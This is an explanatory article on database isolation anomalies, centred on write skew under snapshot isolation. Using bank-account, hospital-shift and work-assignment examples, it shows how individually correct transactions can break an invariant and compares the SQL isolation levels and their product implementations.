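# Write skew and isolation anomalies: how individually correct transactions break a database invariant

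## What makes a transaction correct, and why does it need isolation?

A database usually serves many programs at once, all reading and changing the same data. The people who run it rely on rules about that data, such as that an airline must not sell one seat twice or that a bank must not lose money while moving it between accounts. An isolation anomaly is an outcome that occurs when a database mixes the steps of several programs and that could not occur if it ran them one after another. Some anomalies break a rule that each program keeps when it runs alone. The best known of these is write skew, in which two programs running at the same time read overlapping data, change different items, and together break a condition that each had checked.

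Engineers ran into the general problem in the early 1960s on systems such as the Sabre airline reservation system, although O'Neil, in *Concurrency Control Chapter*, dates the first published explanations to the mid-1970s. The theory that came out of those papers makes programmers responsible for what each program does alone and the database system responsible for what happens when programs run together.

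### A transfer between two accounts

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on concurrency control, describe a database as a set of named data items, each with a value. The values of all the items at one moment make up the database's state. Take a database with just two items, x and y, which hold the balances of two bank accounts with $200 in each. A program that moves $100 from x to y goes through these steps:

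1. Start.
2. Read x. If it is less than 100, report insufficient funds and abort.
3. Write the value just read, minus 100, to x.
4. Read y.
5. Write the value just read, plus 100, to y.
6. Commit.

One run of this program is a transaction, which is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. A transaction ends either by committing, which makes its changes permanent, or by aborting, which undoes them.

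Between steps 3 and 5, x = 100 and y = 200, and $100 is in neither account. If the machine fails then, it loses the program's working memory and cannot finish the job, so after the restart the system must abort the transaction and restore x to 200. Aborts also happen routinely without a machine failure. A program can abort itself, as in step 2, and the system sometimes uses an abort to stop a healthy program and clear a deadlock, in which transactions wait for one another in a circle. In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, Haerder and Reuter (1983) cite an estimate that 3 percent of all transactions end abnormally, though they doubt that the rate is constant.

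Once a transaction has committed, the system may no longer abort it, and its effects must survive later failures. A cash machine should therefore not hand over any notes until the withdrawal is certain to commit. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, borrows the idea of commitment from contract law, where the parties can negotiate freely until they sign, and are then bound. A mistake in a committed transaction can be corrected only by another transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Likewise, if a transaction commits a state that breaks a rule, the database will not undo it, and other programs may act on that state before anyone notices.

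### Invariants, declared and undeclared

Gray (1980), in *A Transaction Model*, treats a state as a function from names to values, which makes it easy to say what a rule is. An invariant is a predicate on states, that is, a condition that is either true or false of any given state, and every committed state must satisfy it. For the two accounts, one invariant is x + y = 400. Another is that neither balance falls below zero. (The older literature uses the term "consistency constraint" for an invariant, and "consistent" for a state that satisfies it.)

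The rules apply to committed states because, in general, they can't be required to hold before a transaction ends. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) point out in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* that the rules can't be enforced at every write, because any transfer passes through a moment when one account has been debited and the other has not yet been credited. They group actions into transactions for this reason.

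Designers declare some invariants to the database. Oracle's *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database Applications* sorts these rules by how much data they cover. "No employee earns more than $100,000" concerns one row of a table at a time, while "Every department has at least one employee" concerns many rows in two tables. Databases handle single-row rules easily. Pachot notes in *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions* that for rules covering many rows, most products have long offered only a few fixed forms: uniqueness within a table, and foreign keys, which require a value in one table to appear in another.

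The SQL standard includes a command for general rules across rows and tables, CREATE ASSERTION, which Oracle added in release 23.26.1. Oracle can delay the check until the end of the transaction, so that one transaction can create a department and then its first employee. If the rule is still broken at commit, the transaction rolls back. PostgreSQL has no such command. Magueta took up the idea in the mailing-list thread *CREATE ASSERTION*, where Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, wrote that everyone who had looked at it had "run away screaming", and gave performance, complexity and deadlock as the reasons.

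Most invariants are not declared to the database and exist only in the application's code or in the minds of the people who wrote it. Eswaran and colleagues observed in 1976 that designers never state most of their assertions, even though all programs depend on them. They thought a complete list would be about as large as the system itself. Step 2 of the transfer enforces one of these undeclared rules by testing whether x holds enough money, but the database receives only a read of x and, later, a write of x. Nothing in those two requests connects them to a rule about negative balances. If the database is to protect undeclared rules, it has to do so without any information about what they are.

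### Correct when run alone

A transaction is individually correct, for a given invariant, if running it alone from any state that satisfies the invariant leaves the database in a state that satisfies it. Gray writes the requirement in the notation that C. A. R. Hoare introduced for reasoning about programs. With I for the invariant, P for the program and Q for the program's own purpose, it is

{I} P {I and Q}

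The left-hand side is what the program may assume when it starts, and the right-hand side is what must be true when it ends. For the transfer, Q would be that $100 has moved. Individual correctness does not require Q. A transfer that moved $10 when the customer had asked for $100 would be a bad program, but it would still be individually correct because it would keep x + y = 400. A transfer that aborts for lack of funds is also individually correct, since it leaves the state unchanged.

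Whether a transaction is individually correct depends on the invariant. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman imagine a bank that adds an item called Total to its database, with the rule that Total equals the sum of all balances. The transfer program needs no change to keep this rule. A deposit program that adds money to one account breaks it, because the program never updates Total. The deposit program was individually correct before the bank added the rule, and the new rule made it incorrect even though its code stayed the same.

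The premise that programs are correct when run alone goes back to a 1976 paper by Eswaran and three colleagues at IBM's laboratory in San Jose. They assume that each transaction, "when executed alone, transforms a consistent state into a new consistent state", but do not argue for this or offer a way to test it. The assumption makes programmers responsible for ensuring that each transaction is correct alone, and the system responsible for preventing interference. If the programmers do their part, transactions run one at a time preserve the invariant, so only interference can break it. Haerder and Reuter credit the same paper with naming the transaction, a narrower version of "spheres of control", an earlier and more ambitious scheme by Bjork and Davies. Garcia-Molina, in *Digital Review* (1999), recalls that the paper was the starting point for his doctoral thesis and says it influenced many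 others.

This division also explains why consistency is the odd one out in ACID, the acronym that Haerder and Reuter coined for the four properties of a transaction: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. The system provides atomicity (all or nothing), isolation, and durability (committed results survive failures). Consistency means that a transaction which commits preserves the consistency of the database, and this depends largely on the programmers. The system can reject a commit that breaks a declared rule, but beyond that, as the lecture slides *Concurrency Control Theory* put it, transaction consistency "is the application's responsibility".

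Isolation lets the programmer reason about a transaction as if it ran alone. The transfer never overdraws x because the program finds at least $100 there at step 2 before taking $100 away at step 3. This assumes that x has not changed between the two steps, which no line of the program checks. The assumption is trivially true when the transaction runs alone. When other transactions are running too, the system must either make it true or ensure that the outcome is the same as if it were.

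Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman assume that transactions affect one another only through the data they store and retrieve. If a clerk reads a figure from one transaction's output on a screen and types it into another, the second transaction depends on the first, but the database has no record of the connection, so the system cannot account for it.

### Why databases interleave

If every transaction is correct alone, running them one at a time is safe but slow. Eswaran and colleagues acknowledge that it would have no drawback if transactions were instantaneous, but transactions spend much of their time waiting. When Gray wrote in 1980, reaching main memory took microseconds and reaching a disk took milliseconds, so a processor that sat idle during one disk read could have made roughly a thousand memory accesses in that time. Haerder and Reuter put the length of a typical transaction between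 10 milliseconds and one second, so a system running them one at a time would complete between one and a hundred per second. Storage is much faster today, but running transactions one at a time still makes a quick lookup wait behind a long report.

So databases interleave transactions, running some steps of one and then some of another. While one transaction waits, the database works on the others. This raises throughput and lets short transactions finish sooner. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman judge that serial execution is a practical way to avoid interference only in the simplest systems.

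A middle course would be to run transactions at the same time only when they use separate data. The 1976 paper rejects this because it is usually impossible to tell in advance exactly which data a transaction will use, so the system has to handle overlaps as they arise.

### Histories

To say which interleavings are acceptable, one needs a way to write them down. A history is the record of the order in which the reads, writes and commits of several transactions happened. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, use a shorthand that has become common. In it, r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads item x, w1[x] means that transaction 1 writes x, and c1 and a1 mean that transaction 1 commits or aborts. The transfer, as transaction 1, becomes

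r1[x] w1[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1

Let transaction 2 be an audit, which reads both balances and prints their sum:

r2[x] r2[y] c2

A history is serial if all the steps of one transaction come before any step of the next. With two transactions, there are two serial histories. The audit reads 100 and 300 if the transfer goes first, or 200 and 200 if the audit goes first, so it prints 400 either way.

An interleaved history mixes the steps, for example like this:

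r1[x] r2[x] r2[y] c2 w1[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1

Here the transfer starts first, and the whole audit runs between the transfer's first read and its first write. The audit reads 200 and 200, and the final balances are 100 and 300, as if the audit had finished before the transfer began. This history is serializable, meaning that its result is the same as that of running its transactions one at a time in some order. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* (2026) reports that the SQL standard defines its strictest setting in almost the same terms.

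Berenson and colleagues give a test for equivalence that works without computing any values. Two steps conflict if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one of them is a write. Each conflict gets an arrow from the transaction that acted first to the one that acted second. In the history above, r2[x] comes before w1[x], and r2[y] comes before w1[y], so both arrows run from the audit to the transfer. Two histories with the same committed transactions and the same arrows are equivalent, so this history is equivalent to the serial one that runs the audit first. The test is slightly stricter than the definition by results, because when a transaction overwrites an item it never read, a history can occasionally have the same effects as a serial one but different arrows.

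The phrase "in some order" means that the system may choose any order. Eswaran and colleagues give the example of several people requesting seats on the same flight. In every acceptable history, the system sells each seat at most once and turns nobody away while a seat is free, but who gets a window seat may differ. All of these outcomes satisfy the invariant. Someone who needs one transaction to come first has to wait for it to commit before submitting the other.

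Programmers still rely on the bargain of 1976. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* page, if they can show that a transaction does the right thing when it runs alone, it will also do the right thing in any mix of serializable transactions, or fail with an error, after which the program can retry it from the start. A companion page recommends serializable transactions to organisations where many programmers work on one complicated database, because they protect the data with very little staff time. An isolation level is the setting that determines which interleavings a database allows, and the guarantee holds only at the strictest level. PostgreSQL lists a "serialization anomaly" as possible at the three weaker levels, meaning that a group of committed transactions can produce a combined result that no one-at-a-time order would produce.

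## How can two correct transactions break a rule together?

Most databases run below the strictest isolation level by default. *Verifying Isolation Levels of Database Implementations for Free Using Separation Logic* (Mathiasen, Timany and Birkedal, 2026) lists Oracle, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and MongoDB as examples. Snapshot isolation is one of the stronger levels below the strictest. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as committed when the transaction began, and two concurrent transactions cannot both commit writes to the same item. These rules prevent much interference between transactions, but two individually correct transactions can satisfy both rules and still break an invariant.

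### Reading from a snapshot

Berenson and colleagues defined snapshot isolation in 1995. It needs a database that keeps several versions of each item, so that a write adds a new version and leaves the old one in place. A transaction then goes through these steps:

1. Start. The system gives the transaction a start timestamp. The committed state of the database at that time is the transaction's snapshot.
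2. Read. For each item, the system returns the latest version that some transaction committed before the start timestamp. It skips versions that are uncommitted or that became permanent later. There is one exception: if the transaction has itself written the item, it reads its own version.
3. Write. The new values stay private to the transaction for the time being.
4. Ask to commit. The system looks at the items the transaction has written. If another transaction has committed a new version of any of them since the start timestamp, the system aborts the one that is asking. This rule has the name first-committer-wins.
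5. Commit. Otherwise the transaction receives a commit timestamp, later than any timestamp so far, and transactions that start after that time can read its writes.

Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh (2012), in *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation*, write the test in step 4 as a short algorithm. For each row r, the system stores lastCommit(r), the time a transaction last committed a change to that row. When a transaction with start timestamp T tries to commit, the system aborts it if lastCommit(r) > T for any row r it has modified. So two transactions conflict only if they overlap in time, meaning that each started before the other committed, and both wrote the same row. The test does not check rows that a transaction has only read.

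The rule works well when both transactions change the same item. *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an item x with the value 50. Transaction 1 is meant to add 10 and transaction 2 is meant to add 20. Both read 50, then transaction 2 writes 70 and commits. If transaction 1 then committed 60, the addition of 20 would be lost. The system prevents this by aborting transaction 1, which can start again, read 70 and write 80.

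Oracle enforces the rule earlier, in a variant that Fekete and colleagues call first-updater-wins. A transaction locks an item when it writes it, rather than when it commits. If a concurrent transaction tries to write the same item while the first is still running, it has to wait. It then aborts if the first commits, or continues if the first aborts. If the first has already committed, the second aborts immediately. The effect is the same as before, since the two transactions can't both commit. PostgreSQL behaves similarly. According to its manual, the losing transaction fails with the message "could not serialize access due to concurrent update", and the application should then retry it from the beginning.

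Snapshot isolation is popular because reads never wait for another transaction's writes, and writes never wait for reads. A read-only transaction also always commits, because it has no writes that could fail the test. The drawback is that the system does not check what a transaction has read, even when the transaction used it to decide what to write.

### Two withdrawals from a couple's accounts

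Fekete and colleagues illustrate the problem with a married couple who have two bank accounts, x and y. The bank lets either balance go below zero as long as the sum stays positive, so the invariant is x + y > 0. At the start, x = 70 and y = 80. Transaction 1 withdraws 100 from x, and transaction 2 withdraws 100 from y. Each first reads both balances and goes ahead only if x + y > 100, so that the sum will still be positive after the withdrawal.

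Suppose transaction 1 runs first. It reads 70 and 80, a sum of 150, and writes x = −30, which reduces the sum to 50. Transaction 2 then reads −30 and 80. Another withdrawal of 100 would take the sum to −50, so transaction 2 aborts, and the final balances are −30 and 80. If transaction 2 runs first, it writes y = −20, and transaction 1 then reads 70 and −20 and aborts. Either way, the couple make one withdrawal and the sum ends at 50. The same reasoning applies to any other valid starting state, because a withdrawal that runs alone either changes nothing or leaves a positive sum.

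Under snapshot isolation the two can also run like this, with the values in brackets:

r1[x=70] r2[x=70] r1[y=80] r2[y=80] w1[x=−30] c1 w2[y=−20] c2

Transaction 1 commits first, leaving balances of −30 and 80, which still satisfy the invariant. When transaction 2 writes y, the database holds x = −30, but transaction 2 is working from a snapshot in which x is 70. When transaction 2 tries to commit, the system checks whether any other transaction has changed y since transaction 2 started. None has, so the commit succeeds. The balances are now −30 and −20, which sum to −50.

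No serial order ends in that state, because the second withdrawal would have read the result of the first and aborted. Like first-committer-wins, first-updater-wins fails to prevent it, because the two transactions lock different items. Transaction 2 took the sum below zero only because it committed last, and transaction 1 would have done so if the commits had come in the opposite order. Berenson and colleagues named this anomaly write skew.

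An example counts as write skew only if each program is correct when it runs alone. Read literally, Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh's example does not meet this condition. It uses the same invariant with x = y = 1, and each transaction subtracts 1 from one of the items "if the constraint condition is still valid". Running alone from the valid state x = 0 and y = 1, the transaction that updates y finds a positive sum, subtracts 1, and leaves a sum of zero, which breaks the invariant. The example works if each transaction checks the sum that its subtraction would leave, as the bank's withdrawals do.

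Could a luckier interleaving, or a better implementation of the same rules, have caught the problem? For the bare pattern of write skew there is a proof that it could not. Mathiasen, Gondelman and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Weak Isolation Levels in Separation Logic*, consider two very small transactions. One reads y and writes 1 to x, while the other reads x and writes 1 to y. They state the commit test as a condition on every item k in the database:

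if the transaction wrote k, then the history of k at commit equals the history of k at the start

Here the history of an item is the list of values that transactions have committed to it. A proof checked step by step in the proof assistant Rocq shows that both transactions commit in every possible interleaving. Mathiasen and colleagues explain in the later paper that only the first transaction ever writes x, so the history of x cannot change before that transaction commits. The same is true of the second transaction and y, so the test finds no change in either history.

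The definition that Fekete and colleagues use allows real products to abort a transaction for additional reasons, such as a concurrent transaction updating a different item on the same page of storage. Such a database might occasionally prevent write skew by accident, but nobody could rely on that.

### Two doctors leave the same shift

In the bank example, each transaction checks the balances first and writes afterwards. A programmer might conclude that the check comes too early, and that moving it to the end would close the gap. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, describe a program that does check at the end. A hospital keeps a table with one row for each doctor and shift, showing whether the doctor is "on duty" or in "reserve". At least one doctor must be on duty in every shift, but nobody has declared this invariant to the database. To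 move doctor D to reserve for shift S, the program does the following:

1. Change the status of doctor D on shift S from "on duty" to "reserve".
2. Count the doctors who are on duty in shift S.
3. If the count is zero, roll back. Otherwise commit.

This program is safe when it runs alone. A transaction reads its own writes, so the count in step 2 reflects the change made in step 1. The program therefore counts the doctors on duty in the state it would commit, and it commits only if there is at least one. If D is the last doctor on the shift, the count is zero and the rollback puts D back on duty.

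Now suppose that D1 and D2 are the only doctors on duty, and both ask to move to reserve at the same time. Transaction 1 changes D1's row to "reserve" and then counts the doctors on duty. It reads its own new version of D1's row but the snapshot's version of D2's row, which is still "on duty", so it counts one doctor, D2. Transaction 2 changes D2's row to "reserve" but reads D1's row as "on duty", so it also counts one doctor, D1. Because each count is one, neither program reaches the rollback.

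Both transactions then try to commit. They changed different rows, so both pass the test, and the shift has no doctor. Each transaction checked a state that included only its own change, but the final state includes both changes, and neither transaction read that state. Moving the check later in the program does not help, because under snapshot isolation a late read returns the same old data as an early one.

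Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, reverse the steps in this example. Each transaction first checks that at least two doctors are on call and then takes one of them off, with the same result. Ports and Grittner point out that PostgreSQL locks each row a transaction updates, but one transaction updates Alice's row and the other updates Bob's, so the locks don't conflict. A system would have caught the conflict if it had also locked the rows each transaction read, or if it had refused to commit a transaction whose reads were out of date.

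Write skew also produces no error. Both programs receive confirmation that they have committed, whereas if two transactions write the same item, one of them gets an error and can try again. Ports and Grittner, one of whom worked on the Wisconsin court system's databases, warn that people often discover the invalid data only much later. By then they can't easily reproduce the interleaving that caused it, so the problem is hard to trace.

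### When there is no row to lock

If the problem is that the system ignores what a transaction has read, the transaction could lock those rows itself. SQL's SELECT FOR UPDATE command reads rows and locks them as though the transaction were about to change them. Fekete and colleagues note that in Oracle this would be enough to make the two bank withdrawals conflict, but they also give an example where it would not be enough.

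A company records its employees' work in a table of assignments, each with an employee, a project, a date and a number of hours. No employee may have more than eight hours of assignments on one day. A transaction that adds an assignment first looks up the employee's existing assignments for that date, adds up the hours, and inserts the new row only if the total including it would be eight or less. Two managers each want to give the same employee five hours on the same day, on different projects. If their transactions run one after the other, the second finds five hours already there and does not insert its row, because the total would be ten.

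When the two transactions run at the same time, both searches find no rows. Each transaction then inserts a five-hour assignment, so the employee ends up with ten hours of work. First-committer-wins does not abort either transaction, because they insert different rows. Repeating the search just before committing would not help either, because each transaction would find only its own new assignment, for a total of five hours.

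SELECT FOR UPDATE locks the rows that a search returns, and these searches returned none because the conflicting assignments did not exist yet. Each manager's transaction relied on the employee having no other assignments that day, and a lock on existing rows cannot guarantee that no new ones appear.

An earlier version of the example, from Berenson and colleagues, has some rows that a transaction could lock. A set of tasks already adds up to seven hours, the limit is again eight, and two concurrent transactions each add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Suppose that both transactions try to lock the existing tasks before adding their own. One gets the locks and the other waits. PostgreSQL's manual specifies that the waiting transaction fails if the first one "actually updated or deleted the row", but not if it merely selected the row for update. The first transaction only adds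 a new task, so in PostgreSQL the second would then obtain the locks and continue with the snapshot it already had, in which the tasks still add up to seven hours. It would add its own task and exceed the limit despite the locks.

An effective lock would have to cover every row that could match the search, including rows not yet inserted. For that reason, Fekete and colleagues treat this case as a separate form of write skew. Each transaction inserts a row that the other's search would have returned if the search had run later, whereas in the bank and hospital examples each transaction changes a row that the other has read.

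### What each transaction takes for granted

All three examples fail because they assume, as the $100 transfer did, that what a program has checked stays true until its write takes effect. The proof that transaction 1 at the bank is individually correct needs x + y > 100 to hold at commit, not just when the program reads the balances. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction's reads "come at one instant and the Writes at another", as Berenson and colleagues put it, and other transactions can commit in between.

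Kaki, Nagar and colleagues (2017), in *Alone Together*, make this precise with a method that computer scientists developed for reasoning about concurrent programs. Let R(σ, σ′) mean that some other transaction can change the state of the database from σ to σ′. A condition φ is stable if no such change can make it false:

if φ(σ) and R(σ, σ′), then φ(σ′), for all σ and σ′

To prove that a transaction is correct in company, one must show that every condition its proof depends on is stable for as long as the proof needs it. The isolation level helps by ruling out some of the changes. Write Δ for the state that the transaction has been reading, Δ′ for the actual committed state, and δ for the transaction's own pending writes. While the transaction is running, snapshot isolation guarantees that Δ′ = Δ as far as the transaction can tell, because it reads only from its snapshot. At commit, the guarantee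 shrinks to

Δ′(k) = Δ(k) for every item k that δ writes

For serializability, Kaki and colleagues require Δ′ = Δ at commit as well, so that the whole database is as the transaction last read it. (This is more than a serializable history strictly needs, since a change to unrelated data would do no harm.)

Write skew happens in the gap between the two guarantees. Transaction 1 at the bank writes x, so snapshot isolation guarantees that x is still 70 when it commits. It guarantees nothing about y, but the proof depends on the sum of x and y. First-committer-wins protects a program's check if the program writes every item the check depends on, as it did when two transactions were adding to the same x. Otherwise, the check can be out of date by the time the program commits its writes.

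Transaction 1 requires a stronger condition than the invariant. For each example, the table compares the two and shows the state that transaction 2 leaves if it runs alone from the starting state.

| Example | Invariant | What transaction 1 needs at commit | State after transaction 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | x + y > 0 | x + y > 100 | x + y = 50 |
| Doctors | at least one doctor on duty | a doctor other than D1 on duty | only D1 on duty |
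| Assignments | at most 8 hours in the day | at most 3 hours already assigned | 5 hours assigned |

In each example, transaction 2 preserves the invariant but destroys the condition that transaction 1 has just checked. Individual correctness does not require a transaction to preserve the conditions that other transactions are relying on. A programmer could hardly write one that did, because other programs' checks are temporary and may not have existed when the programmer wrote the code. The database can't be relied on to prevent this either. It records what each transaction wrote, which is all that first-committer-wins needs, but plain snapshot isolation does not require it to record what each transaction read.

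## Which isolation levels let invariants break, and in what ways?

Snapshot isolation is not one of the levels in the SQL standard. The 1992 edition, SQL-92, has four, which from weakest to strictest are read uncommitted, read committed, repeatable read and serializable. It distinguishes them by three kinds of interference between transactions, which it calls phenomena:

- Dirty read: a transaction reads an item that another transaction has changed but not committed. If the other transaction then rolls back, the first has read a value that never really existed.
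- Non-repeatable read: a transaction reads an item twice and gets different results, because another transaction changed or deleted the item and committed in between.
- Phantom: a transaction runs the same search twice and gets different sets of rows, because another transaction added matching rows and committed in between.

Read uncommitted allows dirty reads, non-repeatable reads and phantoms. Read committed forbids dirty reads, repeatable read also forbids non-repeatable reads, and serializable forbids all three. Berenson and colleagues found that this list of anomalies leaves out several ways correct transactions can break an invariant.

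"A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels" compares the SQL standard's isolation levels with the locking that most SQL products used at the time. A transaction takes a read lock on an item before reading it and a write lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item at once, but while one holds a write lock, the others have to wait to lock that item. The isolation levels built on these locks differ mainly in which read locks a transaction takes and how long it keeps them.

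### Read uncommitted

Suppose the invariant is x = y. Transaction 1 writes 1 to both items and transaction 2 writes 2 to both, so each preserves the invariant when it runs alone. With no locks held to the end of a transaction, this history is possible:

w1[x=1] w2[x=2] w2[y=2] c2 w1[y=1] c1

The database ends with x = 2 and y = 1. This is a dirty write, in which one transaction overwrites an item that another has written but not yet committed. None of the three phenomena covers it, because neither transaction reads anything.

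Dirty writes also prevent a database from undoing an aborted transaction correctly. Suppose transaction 1 writes x, transaction 2 overwrites it, and transaction 1 aborts. If the database restores the original value of x, it erases transaction 2's write. If it leaves x alone and transaction 2 then aborts too, restoring the value that transaction 2 overwrote brings back transaction 1's aborted write. Even the weakest locking systems therefore make transactions hold write locks until they end. Berenson and colleagues recommended that the SQL standard forbid dirty writes at every isolation level.

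In its locking form, read uncommitted requires these write locks but no read locks, so a transaction can read data that another is still changing. In an example adapted from Berenson and colleagues, transaction 1 moves $40 from x to y while transaction 2 reads both balances:

r1[x=50] r1[y=50] w1[x=10] r2[x=10] r2[y=50] c2 w1[y=90] c1

The accounts hold $100 before and after the transfer, but transaction 2 finds a total of $60 because it reads them while $40 is in neither account. If it only prints the total, the stored data stays correct. If it instead uses the two balances to recalculate Total, the bank's stored sum of all balances, this interleaving leaves Total at $60 while the balances add up to $100, even though both programs are individually correct.

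### Read committed

At read committed, a transaction needs a read lock for each read, so it cannot read x until the transfer has committed. It can release the lock as soon as it has read the item, however, and another transaction can then change the item. In the next history, transaction 1 is the reader and transaction 2 makes the $40 transfer:

r1[x=50] r2[x=50] r2[y=50] w2[x=10] w2[y=90] c2 r1[y=90] c1

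Transaction 1 reads only committed values, but it reads x before the transfer and y after it, so it gets a total of 140. This is read skew. If transaction 1 were recalculating Total, it would now write 140 instead of 60.

A transaction at this level can also overwrite a committed change that it has not seen. Let x start at 100, with transaction 1 adding 30 and transaction 2 adding 20:

r1[x=100] r2[x=100] w2[x=120] c2 w1[x=130] c1

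Either serial order would give 150. Here x ends at 130 because the addition of 20 was lost, so this is a lost update. *Catch Lost Updates Before Release* (VanSickle, 2026) describes a test for the same failure in PostgreSQL. An inventory row starts with ten units, and two clients each reserve three. Both read ten and write back seven, so the stock ends at seven when it should be four. The invariant is that the final stock equals the starting stock minus three for every committed reservation.

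The update disappears because each program calculates the new value itself from an outdated read. According to PostgreSQL's manual, two transactions can safely add 100 to the same balance at read committed if each uses a single command that has the database add to the current value. The second command waits for the first transaction to finish and then works on the updated row.

A single command can still give the wrong result if it has to search for its rows. In the manual's example, a table of websites has two rows, with hit counts of 9 and 10. One transaction adds 1 to both counts. Before it commits, another session tries to delete every row with a count of 10. The delete command skips the first row, which still had 9 hits when the command began. It waits for the transaction to commit before handling the second row, then skips that row too because its count is now 11. The command therefore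 deletes nothing, although there was a row with 10 hits both before and after the update. If the two had run one after the other, in either order, it would have deleted one row.

Some products offer cursor stability, a level slightly above read committed. A cursor lets a program step through a query's results one row at a time, and at this level the system locks the current row until the cursor moves on. If the program updates the row while the cursor is there, no other transaction can have changed it since the program read it. This prevents lost updates only for rows read through a cursor. A programmer can protect a few rows at once by opening several cursors, but Berenson and colleagues consider this inconvenient and not at all general.

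### Repeatable read

In the locking version of repeatable read, a transaction holds a read lock on every row it reads until it ends. This prevents read skew, because no other transaction can change x until the reader has also read y and finished. It also prevents lost updates. If two transactions have both read x and then try to update it, each one's read lock blocks the other's write, so they deadlock and the system has to abort one.

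The transaction does not keep a lock on the condition it searched for. Let P stand for the condition "is an active employee" and let z be a stored count of active employees. Transaction 1 lists the employees and then checks the list against the count, while transaction 2 hires someone:

r1[P] w2[insert y to P] r2[z] w2[z] c2 r1[z] c1

Transaction 1 finds a count one higher than the number of names on its list. It holds a lock on every row it found, but the new employee's row did not exist yet when it searched. For the same reason, the two managers who assign work to one employee can exceed the eight-hour limit at this level.

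Lock-based serializable isolation closes this gap with a predicate lock, which covers every row that could match the search condition and lasts until the transaction ends. The second manager then cannot add an assignment while the first manager's transaction depends on there being none.

### Why the three phenomena do not define serializability

SQL-92 requires its top isolation level to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution". But this requirement is in a separate clause from the standard's prominent table of levels and phenomena, and Berenson and colleagues blame the table for the common belief that a database is serializable if it prevents the three phenomena.

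The transfer that produced a total of 60 shows why the belief is wrong. The standard's description of a dirty read includes the writer rolling back, but in that history both transactions commit. Neither transaction reads an item twice or repeats a search. Under a literal reading of the standard, the history therefore contains none of the three phenomena, yet it is not serializable. The same is true of the histories with the total of 140 and the miscounted employees.

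One could read the definitions more broadly. In the notation for histories, the two readings of a dirty read are

strict: w1[x] … r2[x] … (a1 and c2, in either order)

broad: w1[x] … r2[x] … (c1 or a1)

The strict version of each phenomenon covers only harm that has happened. The broad version of a dirty read forbids any read of uncommitted data, whether or not the writer later aborts. The broad version of a non-repeatable read forbids changing an item that a running transaction has read, even if that transaction never reads it again. The broad version of a phantom applies the same rule to rows that match a search. Berenson and colleagues argue that the standard's designers must have meant the broad versions, since the strict ones allow obvious errors. Even with the broad versions, the definition needs to include dirty writes as a fourth phenomenon.

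The repaired definitions describe locking in other words. Forbidding dirty writes has the same effect as holding write locks until the transaction ends, and forbidding the broad phantom is equivalent to holding predicate locks until then. This is awkward because the levels were defined by phenomena to allow databases that do not use locks.

Snapshot isolation is such a design, and neither reading classifies it well. It avoids all three strict phenomena, because a transaction never reads another transaction's uncommitted data, and repeating a read or a search gives the same answer apart from the transaction's own changes. By the standard's table alone, snapshot isolation would therefore qualify as serializable, even though it allows write skew. The broad reading, in contrast, rejects harmless behaviour. If the $40 transfer and the audit send their requests in the order that gave a total of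 60, snapshot isolation returns the old version of x, and the audit reads 50 and 50, just as if it had run first. The broad reading would still forbid the read of x because it comes after an uncommitted write, a rule written for databases with one version of each item.

Reading from a snapshot and preventing the three phenomena are not enough to guarantee that transactions behave as if they ran serially, but some product manuals still imply that they are. OceanBase's *Isolation levels supported in Oracle-compatible mode* describes a serializable level at which queries read only data committed before the transaction started. It lists the three phenomena as prevented and says that transactions seem to run serially.

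### Repeatable read against snapshot isolation

Berenson and colleagues call one isolation level weaker than another if it allows every non-serializable history the other allows and at least one more. In a simplified form of their summary, "yes" means an anomaly can occur at that level. All the levels except snapshot isolation are the repaired, locking versions.

| Level | Dirty write | Dirty read | Lost update | Read skew | Phantom | Write skew |
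|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read committed | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cursor stability | no | no | sometimes | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Repeatable read | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Snapshot isolation | no | no | no | no | sometimes | yes |
| Serializable | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Snapshot isolation is stronger than read committed and prevents lost updates and read skew as well as dirty reads. But neither snapshot isolation nor repeatable read is stronger than the other, because each allows a non-serializable history that the other forbids.

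Repeatable read prevents the couple's two withdrawals from both committing. Each transaction reads both balances and keeps both read locks, so transaction 1 cannot write x and transaction 2 cannot write y. They deadlock, and one aborts. Under snapshot isolation, both commit. However, a transaction at repeatable read that searches twice for active employees can get a longer list the second time. Snapshot isolation prevents this because both searches read the same snapshot.

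The "sometimes" for phantoms under snapshot isolation refers to cases such as the eight-hour limit, where repeating a search within a transaction returns the same result but two insertions together still break the rule. Repeatable read also allows such insertions, so its "no" for write skew applies only when the transactions conflict over existing rows.

### What products deliver under these names

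The SQL standard's default isolation level is serializable, according to training slides from Postgres Pro, a company that sells a version of PostgreSQL. None of the four products below uses that default, and isolation levels with the same name can behave differently in different products.

| Product | Default | REPEATABLE READ | SERIALIZABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | READ COMMITTED | snapshot isolation | serializable |
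| Oracle | READ COMMITTED | not offered | snapshot isolation |
| MySQL (InnoDB) | REPEATABLE READ | plain reads use a snapshot | plain reads take locks |
| SQL Server | READ COMMITTED | read locks on rows, held to the end | locks on searched ranges as well |

The PostgreSQL 18 manual says that PostgreSQL accepts all four standard isolation level names but has only three distinct levels, because READ UNCOMMITTED behaves like READ COMMITTED. At READ COMMITTED, each command gets a new snapshot, so two queries in one transaction can return different data. At REPEATABLE READ, the whole transaction uses one snapshot. The manual identifies this level as snapshot isolation and warns that enforcing business rules there is unlikely to work without careful use of explicit locks.

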